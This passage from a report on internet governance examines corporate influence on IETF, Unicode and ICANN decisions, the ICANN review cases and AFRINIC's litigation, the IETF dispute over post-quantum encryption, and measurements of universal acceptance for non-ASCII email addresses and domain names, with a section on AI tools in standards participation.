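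Commercial groups may also be slow because they work on harder problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared the IETF's standards with its other RFCs, which only provide information or describe an experiment. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that the IETF does not endorse. If difficult technology caused the delay, it should have slowed both. Simcoe found that standards took longer as the commercial share rose from 60 to 100 percent, while the time taken for the other documents stayed about the same.

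He estimated that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The 30-point rise in the 1990s would therefore have added about eight months, which is a large but not paralysing delay given that the average standard in his data took 774 days.

The size of the estimate depends on the method. Comparing documents within the same working group gave 5.4 days per point, and using only standards gave 4.2. Some authors may have turned contested standards into informational documents to escape opposition, which would hide part of the delay. When Simcoe corrected for this, the estimate rose to 12.3 days, but with a wide margin of error. The total slowdown was therefore probably between four months and a year.

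Simcoe's results support the prediction that firms take longer to agree when they have more to gain, but they do not show that the extra time was wasted. Earlier drafts of his paper found that other documents more often cited the standards that had taken longer to agree on, perhaps because debate had improved them or because they were more important to begin with. He also thought one might reasonably conclude that the IETF had handled a difficult change well, given how fast the internet was growing.

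The slowdown was greatest in standards for applications and for carrying data between programs, where companies were inventing new products. Engineers had largely settled the lower-level protocols while few companies had money at stake. This is discouraging for AI agents, because their protocols belong mostly among the applications and companies are already selling agents while engineers argue about how agents should communicate.

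### Who writes the IETF's standards

In Simcoe's data, some 86 percent of drafts had at least one author with a .com address, 18 percent had one at a university, and 5 percent had one with a .gov address. These categories overlap because people from different organisations often write together. Forty-two percent of drafts had an author who had already chaired a working group, so people who judge consensus in one group often make proposals in another.

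*Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) divided the IETF's active participants into area directors at the top, working group chairs below them, and everyone else, and traced who emailed whom. Area directors made up less than 1 percent of active participants throughout the period studied. Communication between the levels had become more diffuse, which, according to the study, might make it harder for them to cooperate.

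Participants' employers are easier to study than their gender, which an email address does not reveal. Women remain a small minority at the IETF. North America's share of RFC authors has fallen over the past two decades as more Europeans and Asians have joined, but most of Africa and Latin America is still thinly represented. Remote access removes the airfare, but *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* (2018) observed that many researchers and people in industry still found contributing "distant and difficult". A newcomer has to follow years of argument on a mailing list in English, usually while doing another job.

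### Who holds the votes at Unicode and ICANN

Companies hold eight of the Unicode Consortium's ten votes. India's ministry of electronics and information technology, the government of Tamil Nadu, Stanford University and the University of California at Berkeley have half a vote each.

Attendance is even more concentrated. The Unicode Consortium's minutes for July 2026 list Adobe, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Berkeley as the members in regular attendance, with 4.5 votes between them. A quorum was 2.25 votes, so any three of the four companies could form one. The Unicode Consortium (2026) recorded the same five members at its April meeting, and neither of the Indian governments was on the list.

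The Unicode Consortium had no governments among its voting members in the 1990s, according to its membership history. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Oman and several Indian states have since joined, some only for a time. No government from Africa, Latin America or East Asia has ever been a voting member.

The consortium's decisions look less corporate than its membership. In July the committee reserved codes for signs in Kannada and Newa, two South Asian scripts, for Arabic letters used in an unusual way of writing Luri, and for a zero that Iranian seminaries use to teach traditional astronomy. The astronomical zero has no obvious benefit for Apple. The committee also had to drop 40 Chisoi characters from version 18.0 because the ISO committee that maintains the matching international standard had removed them. Ken Whistler, a veteran of the consortium, complained that such late removals were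 highly disruptive. The companies have most of the votes, but they depend on specialists to prepare the proposals and on national standards bodies to accept the results.

ICANN has more groups and no simple total. Five of the groups that make policy for generic domain endings represent business: registries, registrars, commercial users, trademark owners and internet providers. Noncommercial users have their own stakeholder group, which includes most of the civil society organisations and academics. Ordinary users have the At-Large structures, but Jongen and Scholte note that the people in them are self-selected and have little systematic contact with the wider public. These volunteers may understand users' problems very well, but users did not choose them as representatives.

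### Who applied for new domain endings

ICANN's 2026 application round provides a rough measure of how far its work reaches. On 17 November, ICANN confirmed that 1,610 applications for new top-level domains would go ahead. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* gives them by region, and ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) has the number of applicants as of 7 October, when there were five more applications:

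| Region | Applicants | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 198 | 864 |
| Europe | 111 | 504 |
| Asia, Australia and the Pacific | 156 | 215 |
| Africa | 7 | 16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 11 |

North America accounts for 54 percent of the applications but 41 percent of the applicants. Applicants there and in Europe asked for more than four domain endings each on average, while those in Asia and the Pacific mostly asked for one. Counting applications therefore understates interest from Asia and the Pacific. Africa and Latin America have small shares by either measure, and together they account for 3 percent of the applicants.

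The base fee to apply for a new domain ending is $227,000, according to Domain Incite, and a new registry also needs staff, servers and customers. Someone in Nairobi can sell goods from a .com or .ke address without wanting to run a domain ending. The application figures are therefore a better measure of who can afford to own part of the naming system, and thinks it worthwhile, than of who uses it.

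Cost is only part of the explanation. ICANN offered lower fees and other help to qualifying small businesses and non-profits. According to ICANN's *ASP Application Submission Deadline Totals*, 75 organisations applied for this support, compared with three in 2012. Ten were in Africa and one was in Latin America and the Caribbean. ICANN fully approved 56, including seven of the African applicants and the one from Latin America and the Caribbean. This was an improvement on 2012, but the support still drew few applicants from the regions that had the fewest. Some organisations may not have known about the round, and Domain Incite questioned whether ICANN had done enough to publicise it outside the English-speaking world. Others may have known about it but seen no business opportunity in it.

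The round also attracted only 22 applications for endings in scripts such as Arabic and Devanagari, about one in seventy of the total. Companies may doubt they can sell such names while some software still rejects them.

### Does unequal participation bias decisions?

Companies supply most of the people and drafts at the IETF and most of the votes at the Unicode Consortium. Critics who speak of capture also need to show that companies get decisions they would not have won on the merits.

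Simcoe's data offer the best test, and the results are mixed. Standards with a university or non-profit author took about five months longer, even after he allowed for how long their other documents took. He suggests that companies can settle disputes by trading concessions across several products and standards, while an academic who works on one standard has little to trade. This puts academics at a disadvantage, and it also suggests that some of the bargaining Resnick condemned does go on.

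Outsiders' drafts moved more slowly but do not seem to have failed more often. University and non-profit authors appear on about 25 percent of all drafts in Simcoe's tables and about 25 percent of the published drafts in his main sample. If companies had regularly blocked academics, the share among published drafts should be lower. But academics may have avoided proposals that they expected companies to oppose, and the data do not include ideas that never became drafts.

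The slowdown is evidence against the version of capture in which companies agree among themselves, because having more companies should then have made the process faster. Instead, they fought one another, as Mueller and Yoo would expect. But a rule that suited every company would pass quickly and look like an easy consensus.

Attendance figures cannot show whether ICANN's decisions favor the people who attend its meetings. Most attendees are European or North American, but researchers would have to link that majority to particular decisions and show that those decisions hurt other people. A better test would be to look at decisions where registries and their customers wanted opposite things, as in the disputes over .org's prices and sale, and see which side usually won.

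Defenders of these bodies reply that expertise and the willingness to implement a standard are also unevenly spread. If the IETF chose its working groups to match the world's population, few members would have run a large mail system or know how one fails. The companies that write the software also have to work with the design, and a standard they refuse to implement helps nobody. The IETF's reputation supports this reply, because ICANN's insiders and the informed outsiders both trusted it more than any other body in the survey, even though companies dominate it.

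This is a good reason for engineers from large companies to write most of a protocol. It is less convincing when a group is deciding which problems to work on or which burdens other people should bear. Engineers at an AI company may know best how an agent should sign a request, but a small hotel knows more about how forty false bookings disrupt a week's business. An open mailing list will get the hotel's knowledge only if someone has time to contribute it.

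### AI tools as participants

AI could make participation easier, because it can translate, summarise long discussions and turn rough notes into good English. It can also attend meetings in someone's place, and standards bodies have begun to debate that use.

In *Request for Reasonable Accommodations Under the ADA*, Palage (2026) asked ICANN to let participants with disabilities use AI agents in its Zoom meetings. Palage, a consultant and longtime participant with hearing loss, argued that the ban on these agents placed an unreasonable burden on him. He also asked for a copy of the policy behind the ban.

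ICANN's site had no written policy on AI agents in teleconferences. In *Request to Use AI Agents in ICANN Teleconferences*, Jeffrey (2026), ICANN's general counsel, told Palage that the ban on them was an administrative practice. Meeting hosts had adopted it after participants complained about automated tools, and neither the community nor the board had formally discussed it. ICANN allowed Zoom's automated transcription but no outside agent that joined a meeting or acted for a participant. Jeffrey cited privacy, accuracy, uncertainty about who was taking part, and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for an agent's contributions. He left room for an exception and asked which functions Palage needed.

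Jeffrey's concerns are reasonable. If an agent makes an objection that its owner has never read, the other participants may spend an hour answering a view that nobody holds. But the ban also shows that a body with hundreds of pages of rules can restrict participation without using any of them. ICANN could publish a distinction between tools that help a person follow the meeting and tools that speak for the person.

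Written comments are harder to police. In *Agentic AI has ICANN in a pickle*, Murphy (2026) wrote that many responses to ICANN's public consultations over the past couple of years looked machine-written to him. He suspected that some people submitted them to qualify for travel funding. This is one experienced reporter's impression, and he did not count the suspect responses.

The IETF has had similar complaints. In an exchange included in an early 2026 email from Moriarty, a participant described badly reasoned messages that appeared to come straight from a language model, followed by oddly polite replies when people pointed out the mistakes. The participant accepted that such tools help people who struggle with English. But anyone could produce a long message in seconds, while volunteers still needed as much time as before to read it.

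Rough consensus is particularly vulnerable to machine-written messages. A chair can disregard a hundred such messages of support, but objections need answers, and a model can produce plausible objections faster than people can answer them. A chair may need to ask for evidence that a person understands the objection and will discuss it. The Unicode Consortium is less vulnerable because extra messages do not create extra votes.

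*LLM Email Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) is an early draft of advice for the IETF, covering emails, slides, chat and comments on shared documents. It describes some people as using AI output uncritically and others as distrusting any message that AI seems to have helped write, because they cannot tell whether it expresses the sender's own view.

Software can draft minutes from a transcript, which would spare a volunteer a dull job, but Murphy calls ICANN's automated transcripts "regularly incorrect and frequently hilarious". A mistake about who objected, and why, could affect a later appeal, so someone who attended would still have to check the draft.

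Farrell and Feng leave out Internet-Drafts, the IETF's technical proposals, because other IETF rules also apply to them. There appears to be no public count of machine-written Internet-Drafts. In the email thread *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, one participant suggested that authors tick a box to say whether they had used AI, and another to say whether they had checked the result. Another participant expected people who submit the worst drafts to lie, perhaps because an employer pays a bonus for each published RFC. The boxes would be easy to add, but they would mostly record AI use by authors who answer honestly.

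## Lawsuits, appeals and contested decisions

Few ICANN or IETF decisions end in an appeal. Those that do are not typical of everyday work, but they show what happens when a company or government badly wants a different outcome. Appeals also produce evidence and written rulings that participants would otherwise have no reason to publish.

### ICANN's Independent Review Process

Under ICANN's Independent Review Process (IRP), independent panels hear complaints that the board or staff broke ICANN's articles of incorporation or bylaws. A panel decides for itself whether they did, but it may not overrule a reasonable business judgement just because it would have chosen differently.

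According to BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen*, a person or organisation bringing a case must show direct harm from something ICANN did or failed to do, and the Empowered Community can also bring cases. Claimants have 120 days to file after learning of the harm, according to ICANNWiki. Panels cannot hear disputes about who runs a country's domain ending, who gets IP addresses, or how IANA's staff record protocol numbers.

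A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules, recommend that it suspend a decision, and divide the costs. Since the 2016 reforms, the winner can ask a court to enforce the ruling. But a panel generally cannot award a domain ending or cancel a contract ICANN has signed with someone else. For example, if ICANN rejects a company's application after an unfair evaluation, the panel can declare the evaluation unfair, but ICANN then makes a new decision and may reject the application again for better reasons.

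ICANN normally pays for the panel, and each side pays its own lawyers. In the registrar Namecheap's case over .org, the panel and its administrators cost about $856,000. Claimants rarely publish their legal bills, but one puts them in the millions. A charity that has to pay $5 more a year for its domain might be able to prove harm, but the lawyers would cost far more than the increase.

The bylaws set a target of six months from the formation of a panel to its ruling. Major cases take much longer. The five below took between 16 and 34 months from filing:

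| Ending | Claimant | Filed | Ruling | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | ICM Registry | June 2008 | February 2010 | ICM got the ending in 2011 |
| .africa | DotConnectAfrica | October 2013 | July 2015 | A rival got it in 2017 |
| .amazon | Amazon | March 2016 | July 2017 | Amazon got it in 2020 |
| .web | Afilias | November 2018 | May 2021 | Verisign got it in 2026 |
| .org | Namecheap | February 2020 | December 2022 | ICANN did not restore the price caps |

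ICANN lost all five at least in part, though it has won other cases.

### Governments against .xxx, .africa and .amazon

ICM Registry, a Florida company, applied to run .xxx, a domain for pornography sites, and in June 2005 ICANN's board voted to negotiate a contract. Conservative groups in the United States organised a protest, and thousands of people wrote to the Commerce Department. In August an official there asked ICANN to delay. Other governments also objected. The board rejected the application in March 2007.

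The review panel found, by two votes to one, that the board had accepted in 2005 that ICM met the criteria, and that the board could not fairly reopen the question. The panel considered its ruling only advisory under the rules of the time. The board followed it anyway and approved the contract in March 2011, although the governments' committee still had doubts. NTIA, part of the same Commerce Department, then let .xxx into the root zone. Government pressure had delayed ICM by more than five years, but it did not amount to a veto.

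DotConnectAfrica (DCA), led by Sophia Bekele, competed for the .africa domain with a South African registry backed by the African Union. ICANN required applicants to have support from at least 60 percent of African governments. In 2013 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee advised it to stop DCA's application, and ICANN did so. An independent review panel later found that ICANN's board should have looked into the reasons for this advice before acting on it.

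ICANN resumed the evaluation within days of the ruling, but in February 2016 it found that DCA lacked the required support. The African Union's commission had endorsed DCA in 2009 but withdrew its endorsement the next year. DCA had already sued in California, although its lawyers had told the review panel that applicants had given up the right to sue and had no other forum. A judge ruled in 2019 that DCA could not win before the panel on that argument and then take the opposite position in court. An appeals court agreed in 2021, by which time the South African registry had been running .africa for four years.

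Bekele says documents from the case revealed misconduct by ICANN's staff, and no trial ever tested that evidence. This is a reasonable complaint about the remedy, but DCA would probably have lost the name even after a faultless evaluation because it lacked the governments' support.

Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to the river and the region, although it was not on ICANN's lists of protected place names. ICANN's committee of governments advised against the application, and the board rejected it in 2014. Amazon challenged the decision, and a majority of the independent review panel held that the board had to judge for itself whether there was a good public policy reason to refuse. Amazon then negotiated at length with the Amazon countries, offering them some names under .amazon and agreeing to block others of cultural importance. The two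 sides never reached a deal, but the board accepted Amazon's offer in May 2019.

The panels objected to ICANN's board treating governments' views as decisive, not to governments having views. Governments delayed .xxx and .amazon for years, but they won outright only on .africa, where ICANN's published rules gave them a say from the start.

### The price and sale of .org

Public Interest Registry, which the Internet Society controls, runs .org. Until 2019 its contract with ICANN limited wholesale price increases to 10 percent a year. ICANN proposed removing the limit from the renewed contract. More than 3,000 people and organisations commented, nearly all of them against the change, but ICANN's staff signed the new contract without the limit.

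ICANN argued that hundreds of other endings now competed with .org, and that customers could renew for up to ten years before a price increase took effect. Competition helps someone choosing a first domain name much more than it helps a charity whose .org address is already on its leaflets, donation forms and thousands of other people's websites.

Namecheap won its review. According to BTW Media, the panel found that removing the caps was a policy choice for the board and ICANN had not made it openly. But the panel could not annul a signed contract. The board commissioned an economic analysis in June 2023 and decided in November 2024 not to pursue new caps.

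Less than five months after signing the 2019 contract, the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities feared that the new owner would raise prices and might give in to demands to take down critics' websites. Ethos promised to limit price increases for eight years and to create a council that could veto some changes. The Internet Society said an endowment would be a steadier source of income than one registry.

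The sale needed ICANN's consent. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse. The board refused on 30 April. Its concerns included the loss of a non-profit owner and the $360 million of debt the deal would have placed on the registry.

Registrants therefore lost on prices and won on the sale. They protested loudly both times, so the volume of comments does not explain the difference. The sale required a public board decision, and an official with legal power over ICANN opposed it, whereas the price caps were a clause in a contract that staff could sign. This suggests that, in designing a standards body, it matters a good deal which decisions staff can make without a vote.

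### A private end to the .web dispute

ICANN auctioned .web in July 2016, and Nu Dot Co won with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, had secretly supplied the money. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this broke the rules and that it should get .web instead.

The panel found that ICANN had handled the complaint unfairly, but it refused to disqualify Nu Dot Co before ICANN had made its own decision. Afilias and Verisign both presented the ruling as good news. Afilias announced that it had prevailed, while Verisign's *IRP Panel Dismisses Afilias’ Claims to Reverse .WEB Auction* emphasised that the auction result stood. Domain Incite reported more accurately that ICANN had lost but Afilias had not won.

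After the ruling became final, ICANN took another 16 months to decide in Verisign's favor, Domain Incite reported. Altanovo, which had inherited the Afilias application, then filed a second case. The panel for that case formed in March 2024 and did not hold its main hearing until November 2025.

Murphy's *.web could be a huge payday for Verisign* (2026) reports that the .web ending finally entered the root zone in July 2026. Verisign said that the parties had resolved all their disputes on confidential terms, and Murphy infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw. If so, a private payment ended a dispute that two public reviews had failed to settle, and nobody will get a ruling on whether ICANN's second decision was lawful. Companies that lose out on .agent may conclude that a long case would give them bargaining power.

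### How litigation disabled AFRINIC

ICANN kept operating during all these cases, but lawsuits disrupted the work of AFRINIC, the non-profit in Mauritius that distributes IP addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean region.

Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. They were IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer kind, and at $20 each would be worth about $126 million. In 2021 AFRINIC tried to take them back, alleging that the company had broken the terms of the allocation, but Cloud Innovation got a court order to stop it.

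Dozens of cases followed, and AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists a $1.8 billion claim against the registry. Directors' terms ran out while lawsuits held up the elections to replace them. *AFRINIC Crisis*, from South Africa's internet providers' association (ISPA), states that AFRINIC had no functioning board or chief executive from 2023. It also mentions allegations of corruption, so AFRINIC's troubles may not all have come from one litigant.

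In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius placed AFRINIC under a receiver, an official appointed to protect its assets and organise elections. AFRINIC appealed. The court confirmed the receivership in October 2024 and allowed two months for an election, according to the NRO, which represents the regional address registries. Voting did not take place until June 2025. Before the vote, ICANN asked the court to intervene. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) reports that both sides claimed the resulting order as a victory. The receiver then annulled the election, and the court set a new deadline of 30 September, according to ISPA's *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025).

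Members elected a board that September. Cloud Innovation had already asked the court to wind up AFRINIC, arguing that only a supervised liquidation could protect the networks that depended on the registry.

AFRINIC has partly recovered. The board and the receiver have appointed Mike Silber as chief executive, starting in January 2027 (NRO, *AFRINIC Appoints Mike Silber as Chief Executive Officer*, 2026). AFRINIC also held a policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026 (Tredger, *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*, 2026). But the receiver, who applied for his release in October 2025, was still in place a year later, and the court has not decided the winding-up case. AFRINIC (2026) announced that ICANN had won permission to join the case, and a judge told CircleID's contributor that the case should return to court in February 2027.

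The two sides also disagree about whether Cloud Innovation is a full member under company law, with the power to vote on how AFRINIC is run, or only a customer that holds addresses. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 requiring AFRINIC to list it as a member, while AFRINIC relies on a ruling eight days later that described it as "simply a resource member" (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). In October 2026, Cloud Innovation's name appeared on the official register, and the receiver demanded its removal.

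ICANN could do little about any of this. Its review panels cannot hear disputes over IP addresses, and its chief executive, Lindqvist (2026), wrote in *Request for Clarification Regarding Reported April 2025 Smart Africa Meeting* that any overstep could damage ICANN's ability to act. AFRINIC's policies came from an open community, but AFRINIC was a small company under one country's law, facing an opponent with far more money at stake. A register of AI agents could easily be in the same position. Its founders should decide in advance who will keep the records if it has no board.

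### The IETF's dispute over post-quantum encryption

IETF disputes are usually about whether consensus existed. The best recent example concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. A powerful quantum computer could break the older methods that TLS uses to agree on secret keys, so engineers are adding a newer one, ML-KEM. They mostly use it in a hybrid with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. In April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether the group should adopt a draft for using ML-KEM alone.

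Two weeks later, a chair announced that there seemed to be consensus. Bernstein, the cryptographer who also objected to the new wording of the IETF's rules, replied in *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* that several people had raised objections. He argued mainly that keeping the older method alongside the new one would add little overhead and would protect users if researchers found a weakness in the new one. In 2022, researchers had used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, another method meant to resist quantum computers. An area director answered that a preference for hybrids did not make ML-KEM flawed, and that people who wanted hybrids could keep using them.

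Bernstein appealed to the IESG, the IETF's steering group, in August. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no procedural failure and declined to rule directly on the adoption. After he appealed again in October, the IESG asked an area director to evaluate the original call, and the director agreed with the chairs.

In April 2026 he took the matter to the Internet Architecture Board, which rejected the appeal. The board later clarified that it had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion. It criticized the area director only for how he had first described the call. The clarification appears in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list.

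Meanwhile, the working group was arguing about whether to publish the draft. The chairs found no consensus after the first final call, in December 2025. In the second, opponents counted 22 against publication and 21 for it. In July 2026, after a third call, the chairs declared rough consensus, and the IESG asked the whole IETF for comments.

Critics on the mailing list complained that the chairs had held three votes and restricted Bernstein's posts during the last one. A participant replied that the IETF does not vote, that chairs may disregard people who turn up only to object, and that Bernstein had repeatedly refused to follow the IETF's mailing list rules. The outcome mattered less than the anger suggests because, as another participant pointed out, the hybrid version was already on its way to becoming a recommended standard, while the disputed draft was only informational and carried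 no recommendation.

Whether there was consensus depends partly on the definition. An almost even split would fail Bradner's test, which requires a dominant view. It could pass Resnick's if the group had answered every objection, but the two sides disagreed about whether "we prefer a safeguard" was an objection that needed a technical answer. The appeals could not settle this, because the reviewers mostly asked whether the chairs had acted within their discretion. Limiting the review in this way is sensible if the chairs are trustworthy, but it does little to reassure people who distrust them.

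The first final call shows that determined opponents can stop a draft, at least for a while. The repeated calls are harder to judge, because asking again is reasonable if the text has improved but also favors whoever can keep participating.

### Mok and Bekele on lessons for AI

Charles Mok, a Stanford University researcher, argued in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that AI governance could learn something from ICANN but should not copy it. He thought the internet had been unusually lucky because the US government wanted to hand over control, capable engineers were ready to take it, and the need for unique names gave ICANN something to charge for. He also said that hardly anyone wants a single AI the way most people once wanted a single internet. He drew the lesson that people outside governments and large companies should share in decisions,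 and he thinks AI governance badly lacks their participation.

Mok also rejected a suggestion that ICANN's accountability was "mostly performative". Bekele (2026), in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, replied that he had ignored the evidence of more than a dozen reviews. She cited her own .africa case and those of Amazon, Namecheap and Dot Registry, the last of which won its review but did not get the domain endings it wanted. She concluded that claimants could prove ICANN wrong and gain nothing, and that AI needed an institution without this history.

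Mok and Bekele disagreed less than this suggests. In the comments on CircleID, Mok protested that he had never proposed ICANN as a model for AI, and said Bekele's examples were "no doubt true". Bekele answered that he had called it a "potential model" in 2024. Neither is a detached observer, since Bekele led the losing applicant for .africa, and Mok is a trustee of the Internet Society and serves on ICANN's nominating committee.

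Bekele is right about remedies, since the ruling in Namecheap's case changed no prices and Afilias spent years winning a declaration that did not get it .web. These cases give less support to her broader claim that the multistakeholder label can hide capture, because no single interest kept winning. African governments won the dispute over .africa, Amazon won .amazon despite governments' objections, and charities stopped an investment firm from buying .org.

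The cases are also weak evidence of how often ICANN decides well. Its 2012 application round drew 1,930 applications and produced more than 1,200 new domain endings, according to ICANN (2023). Even twenty reviews would be about one for every hundred applications. That ratio would not measure how often ICANN errs, because many people with good complaints cannot afford a review, and a decision that satisfies the applicant may still harm the public. To estimate how often ordinary decisions go wrong, researchers would have to examine a random sample of them, including unchallenged ones.

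Alejandro Pisanty, another veteran of internet governance, pointed out in response to Mok's article that AI has no central point of control like the DNS, at least not yet (Pisanty, 2026). Disputes need stronger remedies where such control exists. Someone who loses an argument over a message format can support a different format, so appeals like the IETF's may be enough. But if a dominant agent register wrongly excluded a business, the business could fail long before a panel ruled, so it would need someone with the power to suspend the decision within days.

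## How much software accepts names in every script: the measurements

ICANN could add .भारत to the root zone, but it could not make a shopping website accept an email address ending in .भारत, because the thousands of companies and volunteers who write software don't have to follow ICANN's instructions. Universal acceptance means that all software accepts every valid domain name and email address, in any script and of any length. Testers have measured progress towards it since 2017, and their results are unusually good evidence of what happens to a voluntary standard after everyone has agreed on it.

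### What one email address has to get through

Suppose Anita has the address अनीता@उदाहरण.भारत and wants an account at an online shop. The part after the @ sign has an ASCII form, so old software can handle it. The part before the @ sign has no ASCII form, and other programs may not rewrite it because only Anita's mail server can match it to a mailbox.

The older email standards allowed only ASCII in addresses, as the IETF's *Use of SMTPUTF8 addresses in EPP* (2022) explains. The IETF therefore added an extension called SMTPUTF8 to SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use to pass messages to one another. Anita's address can fail at five points:

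1. **The web form** checks the address and may reject it.
2. **The shop's database** has to store it. A database set up for ASCII may turn the letters into question marks.
3. **The shop's outgoing mail server** contacts the next server, which lists the features it supports. If SMTPUTF8 is on the list, the shop's server marks the message as needing it and sends it. If not, the message has to go back with an error. Hussain (2022), who leads ICANN's work on the subject, pointed out that every server along the path needs the extension.
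4. **Anita's mail server** has to accept the message, and its spam filter has to let it through.
5. **Her mail program** has to fetch and display it. According to Gulbrandsen (2024), in *Unicode in email*, newer protocols for fetching mail handle such addresses as a matter of course, but the older ones need extensions of their own.

Anita can at least see a rejection by the form. If the confirmation email disappears later, she sees nothing, and the shop assumes she lost interest.

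Mail companies can also support these addresses without offering them. The Universal Acceptance Steering Group (UASG), a volunteer group that ICANN funded from 2015 to 2025, tested whether mail software could exchange messages with such addresses and whether it could also host them (UASG, 2021). Gmail and Outlook did well at exchanging messages but only partly supported hosting.

### The standard email field

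HTML, the language of web pages, has a built-in "email" field type. When a developer uses it, the browser checks what the visitor enters against a pattern in the HTML standard. The pattern allows only unaccented Latin letters, digits and some punctuation before the @ sign. The browser can convert Anita's domain to its "xn--" form, which passes. It can't convert अनीता, the part before the @ sign, so it shows an error and doesn't submit the form.

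The developer probably never made a decision about Devanagari. UASG's *Global Evaluation of Websites for Acceptance of E-mail Addresses in 2019* (2019) called the email field "the roadblock to universal acceptance". In March 2026 Arnt Gulbrandsen, who works on the problem at ICANN, still listed email addresses in forms among the things browsers needed to support, according to slides from *Tech Day* (2026), an event of the ccNSO, ICANN's organisation for country endings. Developers can avoid the field by using a plain text box, checking only for an @ sign, and sending a confirmation message.

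### What ICANN's mail server survey counts

The most quoted figure comes from ICANN's survey of mail servers. Support rose from 19.5 percent in 2021 to 29.2 percent in 2026, according to CircleID's *ICANN Sets Guidelines to Advance Universal Acceptance of Internationalized Domains and Email* (2026).

*Email Address Internationalization (EAI) Support Survey tool* (Alvarez, 2022) describes an ICANN program that looks up the mail servers for every domain name listed under about 1,170 generic top-level domains. The program connects to each server's IP addresses, checks whether the server announces SMTPUTF8, and then gives a sender's address in a script such as Cyrillic or Arabic. If the server accepts the address, the program disconnects without sending any mail. A server gets full marks only if all its IP addresses pass.

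Sources disagree about whether the percentage is a share of domains or of servers. CircleID and ICANN's *Universal Acceptance Readiness Evaluations* both call it a share of domains, though the latter adds that it is "based on the number of mail servers". UASG calls it a share of servers. Alvarez's results suggest that it is a share of server names. In 2022 the survey found about 35 million different names in the records, and 20 to 21 percent of them passed in full, which matches the headline series for that year. ICANN's *EAI* also refers to unique names in the mail server records when describing the data.

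Counting servers and counting domains can give very different results. *Draft Results* (Levine and Yao, 2018) reports that in a 2018 sample of .com, 200 of 3,655 servers, or 5.5 percent, supported the extension. Those 200 handled 13.7 percent of the domains, because Gmail and Outlook each serve many domains from a few machines. Counting server names also distorts the total by giving Microsoft's customers far more weight than Google's, because Microsoft normally gives each business customer a separate server name, while Google's customers share a handful. None of these counts measures how many people can receive mail from Anita.

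CircleID notes that ICANN also tested fewer server names in 2026 than in 2021, so part of the rise may come from unready servers going offline. That would explain the whole rise only if a third of the names had dropped out and all of them were unready. Some servers have therefore probably improved, but the true gain could be well below ten points. Even if the full rise is real, two points a year would bring the survey to 100 percent only in the 2060s.

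Alvarez also noted that the survey may miss working servers, because some ignore any unknown client that connects without sending mail, and some use block lists that include the tester. A server can also pass even though its spam filter would discard Anita's message. The survey leaves out country endings unless their registries share their data, so it provides little information about .in or .भारत. Russia's registry runs its own survey of .ru and .рф, whose design is better in that it removes parked domains, which nobody uses for mail, and counts domains and servers separately.

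### Websites, browsers and programming tools

In 2025 UASG tested 1,000 leading global websites and 1,000 that were popular in particular countries, according to UASG's list of its publications. The testers enter different kinds of address in each site's forms and record which ones it accepts. UASG's *Celebrating 10 Years of the Universal Acceptance Steering Group* (2025) gives these results for the global sites:

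| Kind of address | Accepted in 2017 | Accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New short ending | 91% | 97% |
| New long ending | 78% | 90% |
| Entirely in a local script | 8% | 14% |

Most of the small improvement in the last row seems recent. In *Published UASG039 EAI Acceptance Rates of the Top 2,000 Global Websites*, Yao (2022) saw little difference between 2017 and 2022 and warned that the next test might give the same result.

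Checking only that a form accepts an address is also a low standard, because the site may still fail to send mail to it. The Russian registry checks for this in its yearly test of the 300 most popular sites in Russia. Its testers first enter an ordinary ASCII address to make sure the form works, then try three kinds of address containing Cyrillic, and finally check the mailboxes for mail from the site.

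Browsers have done much better with domain names. They once treated a name in another script as a search query, or showed it as a string beginning with "xn--". UASG reports that all major browsers now open the right site and show the name in its own script. But the last full browser tests date from 2022, according to CircleID.

Programming languages are harder to score. Gulbrandsen told the ccNSO's meeting that many were partly ready and any percentage would be hard to defend. Node.js, which developers use to run JavaScript on servers, has two common ways of reading mail, and only one handles addresses like Anita's. Node.js converts names to ASCII well but converts them back badly.

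Shopping platforms show the same gap as websites. CircleID's *Radix Releases UA Readiness Study on E-Commerce Platforms* reports that Radix, which runs many of the newer endings, found strong support for those endings and weaker support for email in other scripts. Radix has a stake in the subject, but its result agrees with UASG's.

### Multiplying the links

When each step offers only partial support, overall support is much lower. If an address has to pass through four links, and each independently accepts it 80 percent of the time, it will get through all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). For the whole chain to work 90 percent of the time, each link would have to work more than 97 percent of the time.

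The links are not really independent, because a company that cares about Indian customers will probably fix its form, database and mail server together. If the same 80 percent of companies got everything right and the rest got everything wrong, the address would get through 80 percent of the time. If each failure hit a different company, it would get through only 20 percent of the time. The four averages are therefore compatible with any success rate from 20 to 80 percent, and finding the actual rate requires a test that follows a message from form to inbox.

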